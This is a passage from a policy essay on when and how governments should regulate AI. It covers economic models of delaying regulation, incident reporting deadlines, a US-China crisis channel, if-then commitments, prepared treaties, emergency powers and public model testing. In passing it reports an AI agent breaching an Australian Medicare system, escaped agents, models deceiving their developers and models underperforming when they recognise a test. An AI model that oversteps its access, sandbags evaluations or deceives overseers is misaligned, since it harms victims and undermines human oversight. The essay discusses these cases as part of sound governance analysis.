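But a real danger may cause harm before the test is finished. Waiting still costs less than acting now if the chance of this is below 75%, or below about 8% if p is 50%. So a government that thinks a danger is unlikely can reasonably wait for good tests, but one that thinks it is as likely as not should be fairly sure that nothing will happen in the meantime before it decides to wait.

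Like harms, rules can be irreversible, which is a reason to delay adopting them. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) gives an example of an anti-pollution policy with an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion and an expected benefit of $2.5 billion. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour adopting it at once. But if the government can wait ten years and find out whether the pollution does more or less damage than expected, waiting is better by $87 million. If the pollutant disappears from the environment at 1% a year instead of 2%, acting now is better by $162 million.

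A published AI model resembles a pollutant that never disappears, which is a reason to act before the model is released. Early action is also easier to justify when a rule expires unless lawmakers renew it, because a mistaken rule then does less harm. For climate change, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that realistic estimates typically favour acting soon, because the damage lasts so long. This doesn't prove the same for AI, because both the damage and the cost of the rules are much less certain.

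Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building up the staff, information and legal powers to regulate later. This preparation would raise r in the formula. If it raised r from 0.2 to 0.4 for the fast harm, waiting would cost 1.3 instead of 1.7 at p = 10%. Acting early costs 1.4, so waiting would be the better choice if the preparation cost less than 0.1. Winter and Bullock would accept a far higher cost, since they think governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation.

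### If the damage may be permanent, adopt slowly

Two economic models of AI adoption allow for learning and reach nearly opposite conclusions. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. With probability p, the new technology will eventually cause a disaster. Every industry using it will then suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some won't be able to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

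An industry should switch when

extra output now > p × λ × η × loss if it can't switch back

Here λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if there is going to be one, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. The right side is the expected loss from using the technology now instead of waiting a little longer.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, p starts at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the industries using the technology couldn't switch back, and the damage would be one to five times what they produce. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years, with most industries switching late in that period. By their formula, only about 3% of industries should have switched after 20 years, even though p has fallen to about 8% by then, and about 29% should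 have switched after 30 years.

If the new technology improves 1.8 points faster than the old one, full adoption should take even longer, almost 60 years. Faster improvement slows adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because most of the benefit of fast growth lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. This applies only if the damage would exceed what the technology produces. Otherwise, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

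Companies will switch to a new technology too early if nobody stops them, because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ between industries, or keeping the technology out of the industries where it is most dangerous until the risk has fallen.

The 40-year figure depends on the assumed average time before a disaster, so it isn't a forecast. If that time were two years instead of 20, the same formula would give full adoption after about 12 years, because people would learn much sooner whether the technology was safe. The result also depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's simplifying assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many industries use the technology, which means that waiting gives up some output but doesn't slow learning.

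### If only use reveals the harm, adopt faster

The economist Joshua Gans drops that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, a government decides how much AI use to allow in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit b per period. With probability p, it also does damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible use that the government allows, so full use is certain to reveal the harm and a complete ban reveals nothing.

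Suppose adoption is reversible. If AI proves harmful in the first period, the government withdraws it, and otherwise the country enjoys b again in the second. If the government gives the second period a weight of δ, allowing full use at once is worthwhile when

b − pd + δ(1 − p)b > 0

or, equivalently, when p < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (Gans's January 2024 draft has d − δb in the denominator, which doesn't follow from his own equation for the benefit.)

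As an invented example, let b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. A government that can't learn from use should allow AI only if p is below 25%. If use reveals the harm, the limit rises to about 39%. At p = 35%, a government that allows AI expects to lose 0.4 in the first period, but what it learns is worth about 0.59 in the second.

If adoption is irreversible, any use that the government has already allowed continues even after people discover the harm. Gans finds that an optimistic government should then hold back somewhat, while a mildly pessimistic one should still allow some use in order to learn. He also considers what he calls lab learning, in which researchers can discover the harm without anybody adopting AI, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume. The table applies his model to the invented numbers, with laboratory tests that have a 50% chance of revealing a real harm. It shows how much of the possible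 use the government should allow in the first period:

| How people learn, and whether adoption is reversible | p = 20% | p = 27% | p = 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | All | None | None |
| From use, reversible | All | All | All |
| From use, irreversible | 69% | 45% | None |
| From tests, reversible | All | None | None |
| From tests, irreversible | None | None | None |

At p = 20%, a government facing irreversible adoption should allow 69% of possible use if it can learn only from use, but none yet if it can wait for the tests. The benefits, damage and probability are the same in both cases, so the two models give different results mainly because they assume different sources of knowledge.

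### Which assumption fits AI?

Economists had a similar disagreement about nature conservation in the 1980s. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) distinguished dependent learning, which requires going ahead with a project, from independent learning, which comes from separate research. An oil company has to drill off the coast of California to find out whether there is enough oil, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting down the forest. They thought independent learning was often more relevant to environmental harm, and that even when people can learn only by going ahead, a small trial may be enough.

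Researchers can test whether an unreleased model can break into a network, but they can hardly test how several years of using a chatbot will change the way children study. Gans notes that laboratory tests work less well when the effect depends on how people change their behaviour, as in education and social media. But Acemoglu and Lensman use schools as an example of irreversibility, because it may be impossible to remove chatbots from them even after it is clear that students learn less. Schools therefore seem to fit Gans's irreversible case, which favours starting with limited use.

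The biased hiring tool fits his reversible case better. Much of the bias may appear only when employers use the software on real applicants, and regulators can then withdraw it. This favours allowing the tool and watching it closely, though any bias will harm applicants before regulators can respond.

Gans's reasoning doesn't hold for a pathogen made with AI help. Use would reveal the danger through an outbreak, when the damage could already be irreversible. Gans doesn't claim otherwise, because he is considering more familiar harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity. For a pathogen, Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions are more realistic, provided that somebody uses the delay to research whether a model can help a novice make a virus, since time alone won't show this.

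### Later models

Some papers look for policies between a ban and unrestricted use. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) propose a two-step decision. A regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited trial. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to release the system to the public or withdraw it. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) finds that making companies liable after a harm often works better than restricting them beforehand, depending on how large the harm is relative to the benefits. For cross-border harm, this assumes that foreign victims can collect compensation.

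*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning both from a technology's use and from the passage of time. In the model, a company expands a technology irreversibly, and it may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to other people. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how fast the company may expand and changes as evidence arrives. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), recommended a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experiments.

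The speed limit is attractive because the regulator doesn't have to know how the company learns. But the proof doesn't show how high the limit should be for AI, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how to enforce it.

Delay can also give researchers time to make AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much time they might need, using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI. At full speed, developers go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk below about 1%, but can delay development by only 12 months before a rival catches up, which leaves 30 months in total.

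Without new safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. This would take about 17 months if they used all the developer's computing power and were as productive as in the scenario. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as in the scenario. Even that may not be enough, because the developer also needs computing power to build the models. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, and the 75% is a judgement, so the result is more useful for identifying what a regulator would need to know than for deciding how long a pause should last.

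Acting early doesn't always require delaying model releases. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which the developer moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on, and still releases every model on its original date. The chance of catastrophe in this scenario falls from 75% to 51%, while customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the period.

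Delay may also mean losing lives that better AI could have saved. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In the threshold formula, those lives are part of C. Raising C from 1 to 5 raises the threshold for the fast harm from 8% to 29%. But Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist. Counting future generations as well would make L much higher and lower the threshold again.

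## What can be prepared in advance so that a response comes in time?

Governments can do much of the work of responding before a harm begins. In the earlier illustration of a pathogen, the response took 20 weeks and the outbreak was beyond control after ten. If governments had already agreed on what each would do, they would not need the eight weeks of negotiation. A standing contact point might also cut notification from a week to a day, and an emergency plan might cut the decision from two weeks to three days. Detection would still take three weeks and implementation six, for a total of 67 days. The response would then come three days before the outbreak got out of control, though it would come three days too late without the contact point.

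Winter and Bullock call their strategy of preparing now and regulating later "radical optionality". It rests on five assumptions:

- AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within about ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks.
- Nobody knows how it will develop or how best to govern it.
- Governments will have to govern it somehow, because it has military as well as civilian uses.
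- They need a long time to build the capacity to do this well.

Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to collect reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, share information with allies and test models before release. They also want legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft. They expect taxpayers to bear the cost and companies to notice hardly any burden. They probably underestimate the burden on companies, because mandatory testing can delay a product. Anyone who doubts that the benefits will outweigh the risks will also want restrictions now. Of the five assumptions, the one that preparation takes a long time seems safest, given that nuclear inspections took about two years to set up.

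Wilkinson and colleagues recommend many of the same things, but they care most about what will be ready when a crisis comes.

### Reporting duties

A duty to report incidents speeds up notification. It can also speed up detection if a regulator sees the same odd behaviour in reports from several companies.

| Rules | Usual deadline | Deadline for the worst cases |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
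| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| US federal law | None | None |

The EU has been postponing its main rules for high-risk systems, so the duties on general-purpose models matter more for now. The code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

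OpenAI emailed the Australian agency about the Medicare breach on day 84, at least 29 days after its own staff had noted it. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have brought the email forward by at least 26 days, and a 15-day deadline by at least 14. Neither would have shortened the time OpenAI took to notice what its agent had done.

But California's law probably wouldn't have covered the breach. It covers a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, and a model that deceives its own developer only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Companies send these reports to authorities in the EU, California or New York, and none of the rules requires anyone to tell a victim in Australia.

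The largest gap is in US federal law. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. A bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, had stalled in Congress when they wrote in October 2026. The administration's AI task force is designing ways to report breaches and hacks, but it isn't a regulator, so another body would have to make its recommendations binding. That month NIST, the federal standards agency, issued guidance with the NSA and CISA on control incidents, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control. The guidance can help companies that want to report incidents, but it doesn't require any company to do so.

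China requires faster reporting of serious cybersecurity incidents in general. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report them, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. Even so, Lee and Hedlin think that the leading AI companies in both countries don't provide the information the two governments would need to warn each other.

Reporting rules can also backfire. The deadline usually runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that searches its records less carefully has fewer deadlines to meet. A company can also spend weeks establishing what happened before it admits that it is aware of an incident. The EU's cybersecurity rules for essential services deal with this by splitting the report into a brief warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month. An AI law could copy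 this structure, since a victim can start closing a hole in its system long before anybody understands why an agent exploited it.

Too many reports are also a problem. If developers had to report every minor attempt by an agent to overstep its instructions, a small office would spend most of its time on incidents like failed logins and might miss a serious one.

### The line between Washington and Beijing

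An incident channel is an agreed line of communication that governments or companies use to warn each other of a serious AI incident. It speeds up notification across borders. It may also help a government decide faster how to respond, because a government that knows it is dealing with an accident doesn't have to spend days considering whether it is under attack.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up such a channel at their summit in Washington in late September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also promised a separate dialogue on AI risks and a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. But Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that he didn't want to open up American AI to China while America was ahead.

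War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes this as a confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to blunder into a conflict. It is not arms control, and the American and Chinese plans include no means of verification or enforcement. Because such measures are voluntary, either side can drop them fairly easily. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement of this kind.

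The next meeting added little in writing. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who had led the first round of the AI dialogue in September, were due to hold the next round on 27 November, according to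 UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

The public statements leave open what counts as an incident and who answers. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differ on which incidents the channel would cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the Medicare breach would count under Triolo's definition but not under Chan's.

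The broader definition seems better for this purpose, because the worst misunderstanding could follow an intrusion that did almost no damage but reached a military network. A government that waited for serious harm before calling would be explaining itself after the other side had begun to retaliate. The broader definition would lead to more calls, most of them about minor incidents, but a few routine calls a month would also show that the line works.

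Triolo suggests that technical staff in existing AI safety bodies or new regulators should respond. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. These proposals are compatible, since specialists can handle ordinary cases and pass on the rare one that needs a president's attention. The United States and the Soviet Union gradually built a similar arrangement. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they added permanent centres for nuclear risks in the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry, and in 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres' work to computer incidents. War on the Rocks reports that Barack Obama used the line in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American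 election.

The obvious worry about the channel is that nobody will answer. In February 2023, after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* discusses how China handled COVID-19 and suggests that it would withhold information after a major AI incident. Washington might do the same after an accident that revealed what its best models could do. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, but only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

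Regular use of a crisis hotline would help somewhat. Operators of the line between Washington and Moscow have traditionally exchanged test messages every hour, which lets them find faults before a crisis. Practice can keep the equipment and staff ready, but a minister can still refuse to take a call.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime provides a wider and more ordinary channel by requiring each member to have a contact point that other members can reach at any time. The contact point gives technical advice, helps trace suspects and gets computer data preserved before somebody deletes it. About 80 countries belong to the convention, including the United States and Australia, so Australian police could have used the network to ask for OpenAI's logs to be preserved.

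But they would first have had to know about the breach. The network is mainly for answering requests. The Budapest Convention lets a country volunteer information to another but doesn't require it, and the country hosting a runaway agent may be the only one that knows there is a problem. Countries that set up an AI channel therefore need a duty to warn each other. China also isn't a party to the Budapest Convention. It has signed a newer United Nations convention on cybercrime, which provides for a similar network, but the United States did not sign that one when it opened for signature in October 2025.

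Triolo agrees with Lee and Hedlin that each government first needs reports from its own companies, or its officials will have nothing to pass on. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed both a crisis line to Beijing and domestic reporting of serious failures, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*. At present the United States is building the crisis line without requiring companies to report such failures.

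### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific measure once a stated condition is met, such as a model gaining a dangerous capability. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until outsiders can't get that help from it. The developer has to do little unless the capability appears. By then, it has already decided how to respond, and it made that decision when no product launch depended on it.

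At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. California now requires the largest developers to publish such plans and follow them. A developer may still change its plan if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

That exception matters because companies do rewrite their plans. Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train more capable models unless its safeguards were adequate. It dropped this promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping would do little good if competitors carried on. The argument may be right, but the change shows that a company can drop a promise it makes to itself. Since 2025, OpenAI's plan has allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

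Governments could promise each other in advance how they will respond to warning signs from AI. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which she thinks could work without trust. Each side would still need a way to find out whether the other had seen a warning sign. Otherwise, a country that kept its promise wouldn't know whether it was the only one doing so.

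The threshold is the hardest part to get right. If protective measures take m months to prepare and the capability doubles every d months, the trigger has to lie well below the dangerous level:

trigger = dangerous level / 2^(m/d)

AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks AI can do doubles every 4.7 months. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can carry out attacks that would take an expert 20 hours, and defenders need six months to prepare. At that rate, the trigger for starting to prepare should be tasks that take an expert about 8.3 hours. If defenders need a year, it should be about 3.4 hours. Testing only every three months means a model could pass the trigger up to three months before anyone notices, so the six-month trigger should drop from 8.3 to about 5.3 hours.

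A trigger that low will go off early, and sometimes for a model that turns out to be harmless. That may not matter if the measure is a temporary extra check on users, but if it is a ban, companies will fight to raise the trigger, and they may be right to.

The success rate at which a rule takes effect also matters. If a rule applied only to models that complete the simulated network attack in at least half of their attempts, it would not have covered Kimi K3, which succeeded in one of ten. Yet a criminal who used a model with a 10% chance of success on ten similar targets would have about a 65% chance of breaking into at least one.

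Developers can also game a threshold. They might choose an easy test, give the model too little time, or hold one measured skill just below the threshold while improving the rest of the model. A model might also stay below the threshold by performing worse when it recognises a test. A partial solution is to apply the safeguards unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic did roughly this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for biological weapons.

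### Treaties written before anyone needs them

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft agreements now and keep them until a crisis makes agreement possible. This shortens the agreement part of R, which is often the longest part when many countries have to act. Each draft would have a fixed core covering the main duties, key definitions and a general approach to enforcement. Separate modules would be added to the core as needed, so after a market failure governments could use the one for finance and leave out the one on biological weapons. Existing institutions would handle as much of the enforcement as possible.

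One example of a text prepared in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the ozone treaty to another group of gases, the HFCs. The United States had a complete draft years before governments were ready to accept it. The draft saved work at the end, but countries had first proposed limits on HFCs in 2009 and still argued for seven years. The IAEA's guidelines from before the Chernobyl accident better show how a prepared text can speed up a response, because the accident suddenly removed most of the disagreement.

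No draft of this kind for AI has the backing of both the United States and China. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that governments could explore one informally at the UN without committing to it. International bodies could also write emergency procedures within their existing powers. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its existing arrangements for coordinating in a financial crisis to cover one caused by AI, without a new treaty.

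The text should also say how the agreement starts. Governments can apply a treaty provisionally, before enough of them have ratified it. GATT, the 1947 trade agreement, operated this way from January 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. A clause allowing this could save much of the 22 months that a typical agreement in KEI's list took to enter into force, though some governments need their parliament's approval to use one.

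How an agreement ends deserves as much care, because officials will be writing restrictions on a technology they understand poorly. There are at least three choices:

- **A fixed term.** The restrictions lapse after, say, two years unless governments renew them. This limits the damage from a bad rule, but a good one can lapse too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.
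- **Withdrawal with notice.** The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave after three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea invoked this clause in 2003. For AI, three months may be too short, since other countries could need longer than that to prepare for whatever the departing country was about to release.
- **A condition.** The restrictions end when something specified has happened, such as agreed testers finding that a safeguard works. This ties the rule to its purpose, but whoever controls the test then controls when the rule ends.

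Governments are more willing to sign an agreement that is easy to leave, but they are less able to rely on each other under it. It would make sense for the parts of an AI agreement to last for different lengths of time. A duty to warn a neighbour about an escaped agent could last indefinitely, because it is easy to fulfil and will not go out of date. A limit on training should probably expire unless governments renew it. Rules that keep inspectors from revealing company secrets should continue after the rest of the agreement ends, or companies will not want to let inspectors in.

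A draft prepared in advance can go out of date. One written in 2023 might have focused on chatbots and omitted agents that break into other people's computers. Diplomats therefore have to revise the draft every year or so, which is dull work when there is no crisis.

### Emergency powers and plans

An emergency plan helps governments decide and act faster, because officials already know who may order what. Wilkinson and colleagues want powers that take effect automatically when conditions set in advance are met. Governments could then demand data from companies, temporarily restrict what an AI system may do, and alert other countries. Courts and parliaments would oversee how governments use these powers.

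Technical preparation matters as much, because shutdown controls have to be built before they are needed. Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish circuit breakers, which trip when a model starts to produce certain dangerous outputs, from kill switches, which stop or pause a whole system. For automated systems that can do damage within minutes, these may be the only measures fast enough to help. Neither control works on a copy of an open-weight model if the copy's owner has removed it.

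They also suggest regular exercises and rapid-response teams of experts from allied countries' safety institutes, similar to the teams that WHO sends to outbreaks. Exercises are an easy way to find problems, such as an emergency number that nobody monitors at weekends.

China has gone furthest in planning for AI emergencies. Its general disaster system has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. The authorities have been extending this system to AI, and the national emergency plan of February 2025 mentions AI risks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that concrete measures for prevention and warning were still being developed. According to Lee and Hedlin, the country's internet regulator has since demanded safety testing, ways of tracing models, and protection against loss of control. They add that the government has broad power over technology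 companies but splits AI supervision among several ministries and agencies. In an emergency, these bodies would have to agree among themselves before anyone contacted the US government.

The United States has shown that it can act within three days, as it did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic suspend its models. What it lacked was a public standard for doing so. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most capable models, according to Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what else they would do:

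- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give the government these powers without setting binding federal safety standards for developers to meet.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

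None of these proposals is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028. Schiff's bill goes beyond preparation because it would require permission for every advanced model, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

Emergency powers tend to last longer than the emergencies that prompt them. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force in 2025 because presidents can renew such declarations every year. Under Britain's stricter Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can then make new ones.

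Governments would be especially tempted to misuse a power to switch off AI systems once courts, newspapers and opposition parties depended on those systems. A government could suspend a model because it gave good answers to questions about corruption, and call this a security measure. If the government kept its reasons secret, it would be hard to tell such a case from a real security threat. The law should therefore require the government to publish its reasons, after a short delay if necessary, and let the company appeal to a judge within days. These safeguards would slow the response very little if the order took effect before the hearing.

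### Who can test the models?

Public testers speed up detection and can often find a danger before it causes harm. They also speed up the decision, because a minister who hears that a model is dangerous will want a second opinion from someone independent of the company selling it.

The two best-known testing bodies have very different budgets. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the US Commerce Department's testing centre at $15 million and that of Britain's AISI at almost $90 million. They report that American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. The American budget comes to about $254,000 per notable American model, which wouldn't pay many specialists for a year once the centre had bought computing power. Comparing budgets per domestic model overstates Britain's advantage a little, because AISI mostly tests other countries' models, but it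 is still odd that the country with most of the developers spends a sixth as much. China has no single specialised body of this kind.

Wilkinson and colleagues want safety institutes to become public authorities with a formal role in a crisis. The institutes have the expertise, and their agreements with developers give them access that other public bodies lack. But much of that access is voluntary, and a company may be less willing to show an unreleased model to an institute that can recommend shutting it down. Governments that give the institutes this role will probably need to give them a legal right of access at the same time.

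Even with more money, testers can miss a capability that somebody discovers later, and testing can itself cause incidents, as it did in the British test runs of July 2026. As a stopgap, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest adding outside monitoring, in which third parties look for unusual patterns in what AI systems do in public, much as financial regulators watch a market before they ask to see a firm's books. Such monitoring might have caught the agents that filled a German wiki, but it could not have caught one that quietly read files on a server.

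### When preparation becomes an excuse

All these measures appeal to people who don't want restrictions yet, which makes the measures easier to adopt. But a government can also announce a task force, a dialogue and a set of principles while putting off a rule it already has enough evidence to make. Companies may support preparation because it can delay such rules.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

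In December the companies accepted dates, which Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

- **By 31 December 2026:** Each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- **By 31 January 2027:** Each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is complying.

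Controls like these might have caught the Medicare agent in June instead of August, so the Accord could speed up detection more than any treaty would, and could do so within weeks. But Lee and Hedlin point out that it doesn't require companies to notify regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting. It also seems to leave most safety testing to the companies. Under the Accord, an auditor who found a serious problem would report it to the company paying for the audit.

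Winter and Bullock would not accept the Accord as a substitute for public capacity, since they want governments to have their own information and staff. But their strategy is open to the same abuse, because governments are supposed to regulate when the need becomes clear, and a government that doesn't want to regulate can always say that the need isn't clear yet.

A legislature can make this harder by deciding in advance what happens if nobody acts. For instance, it could give officials 18 months to write detailed reporting rules, with a simple 72-hour reporting duty taking effect if they miss the deadline. The Accord has no such default, and no penalty for signatory companies whose board committees don't meet by the end of January.
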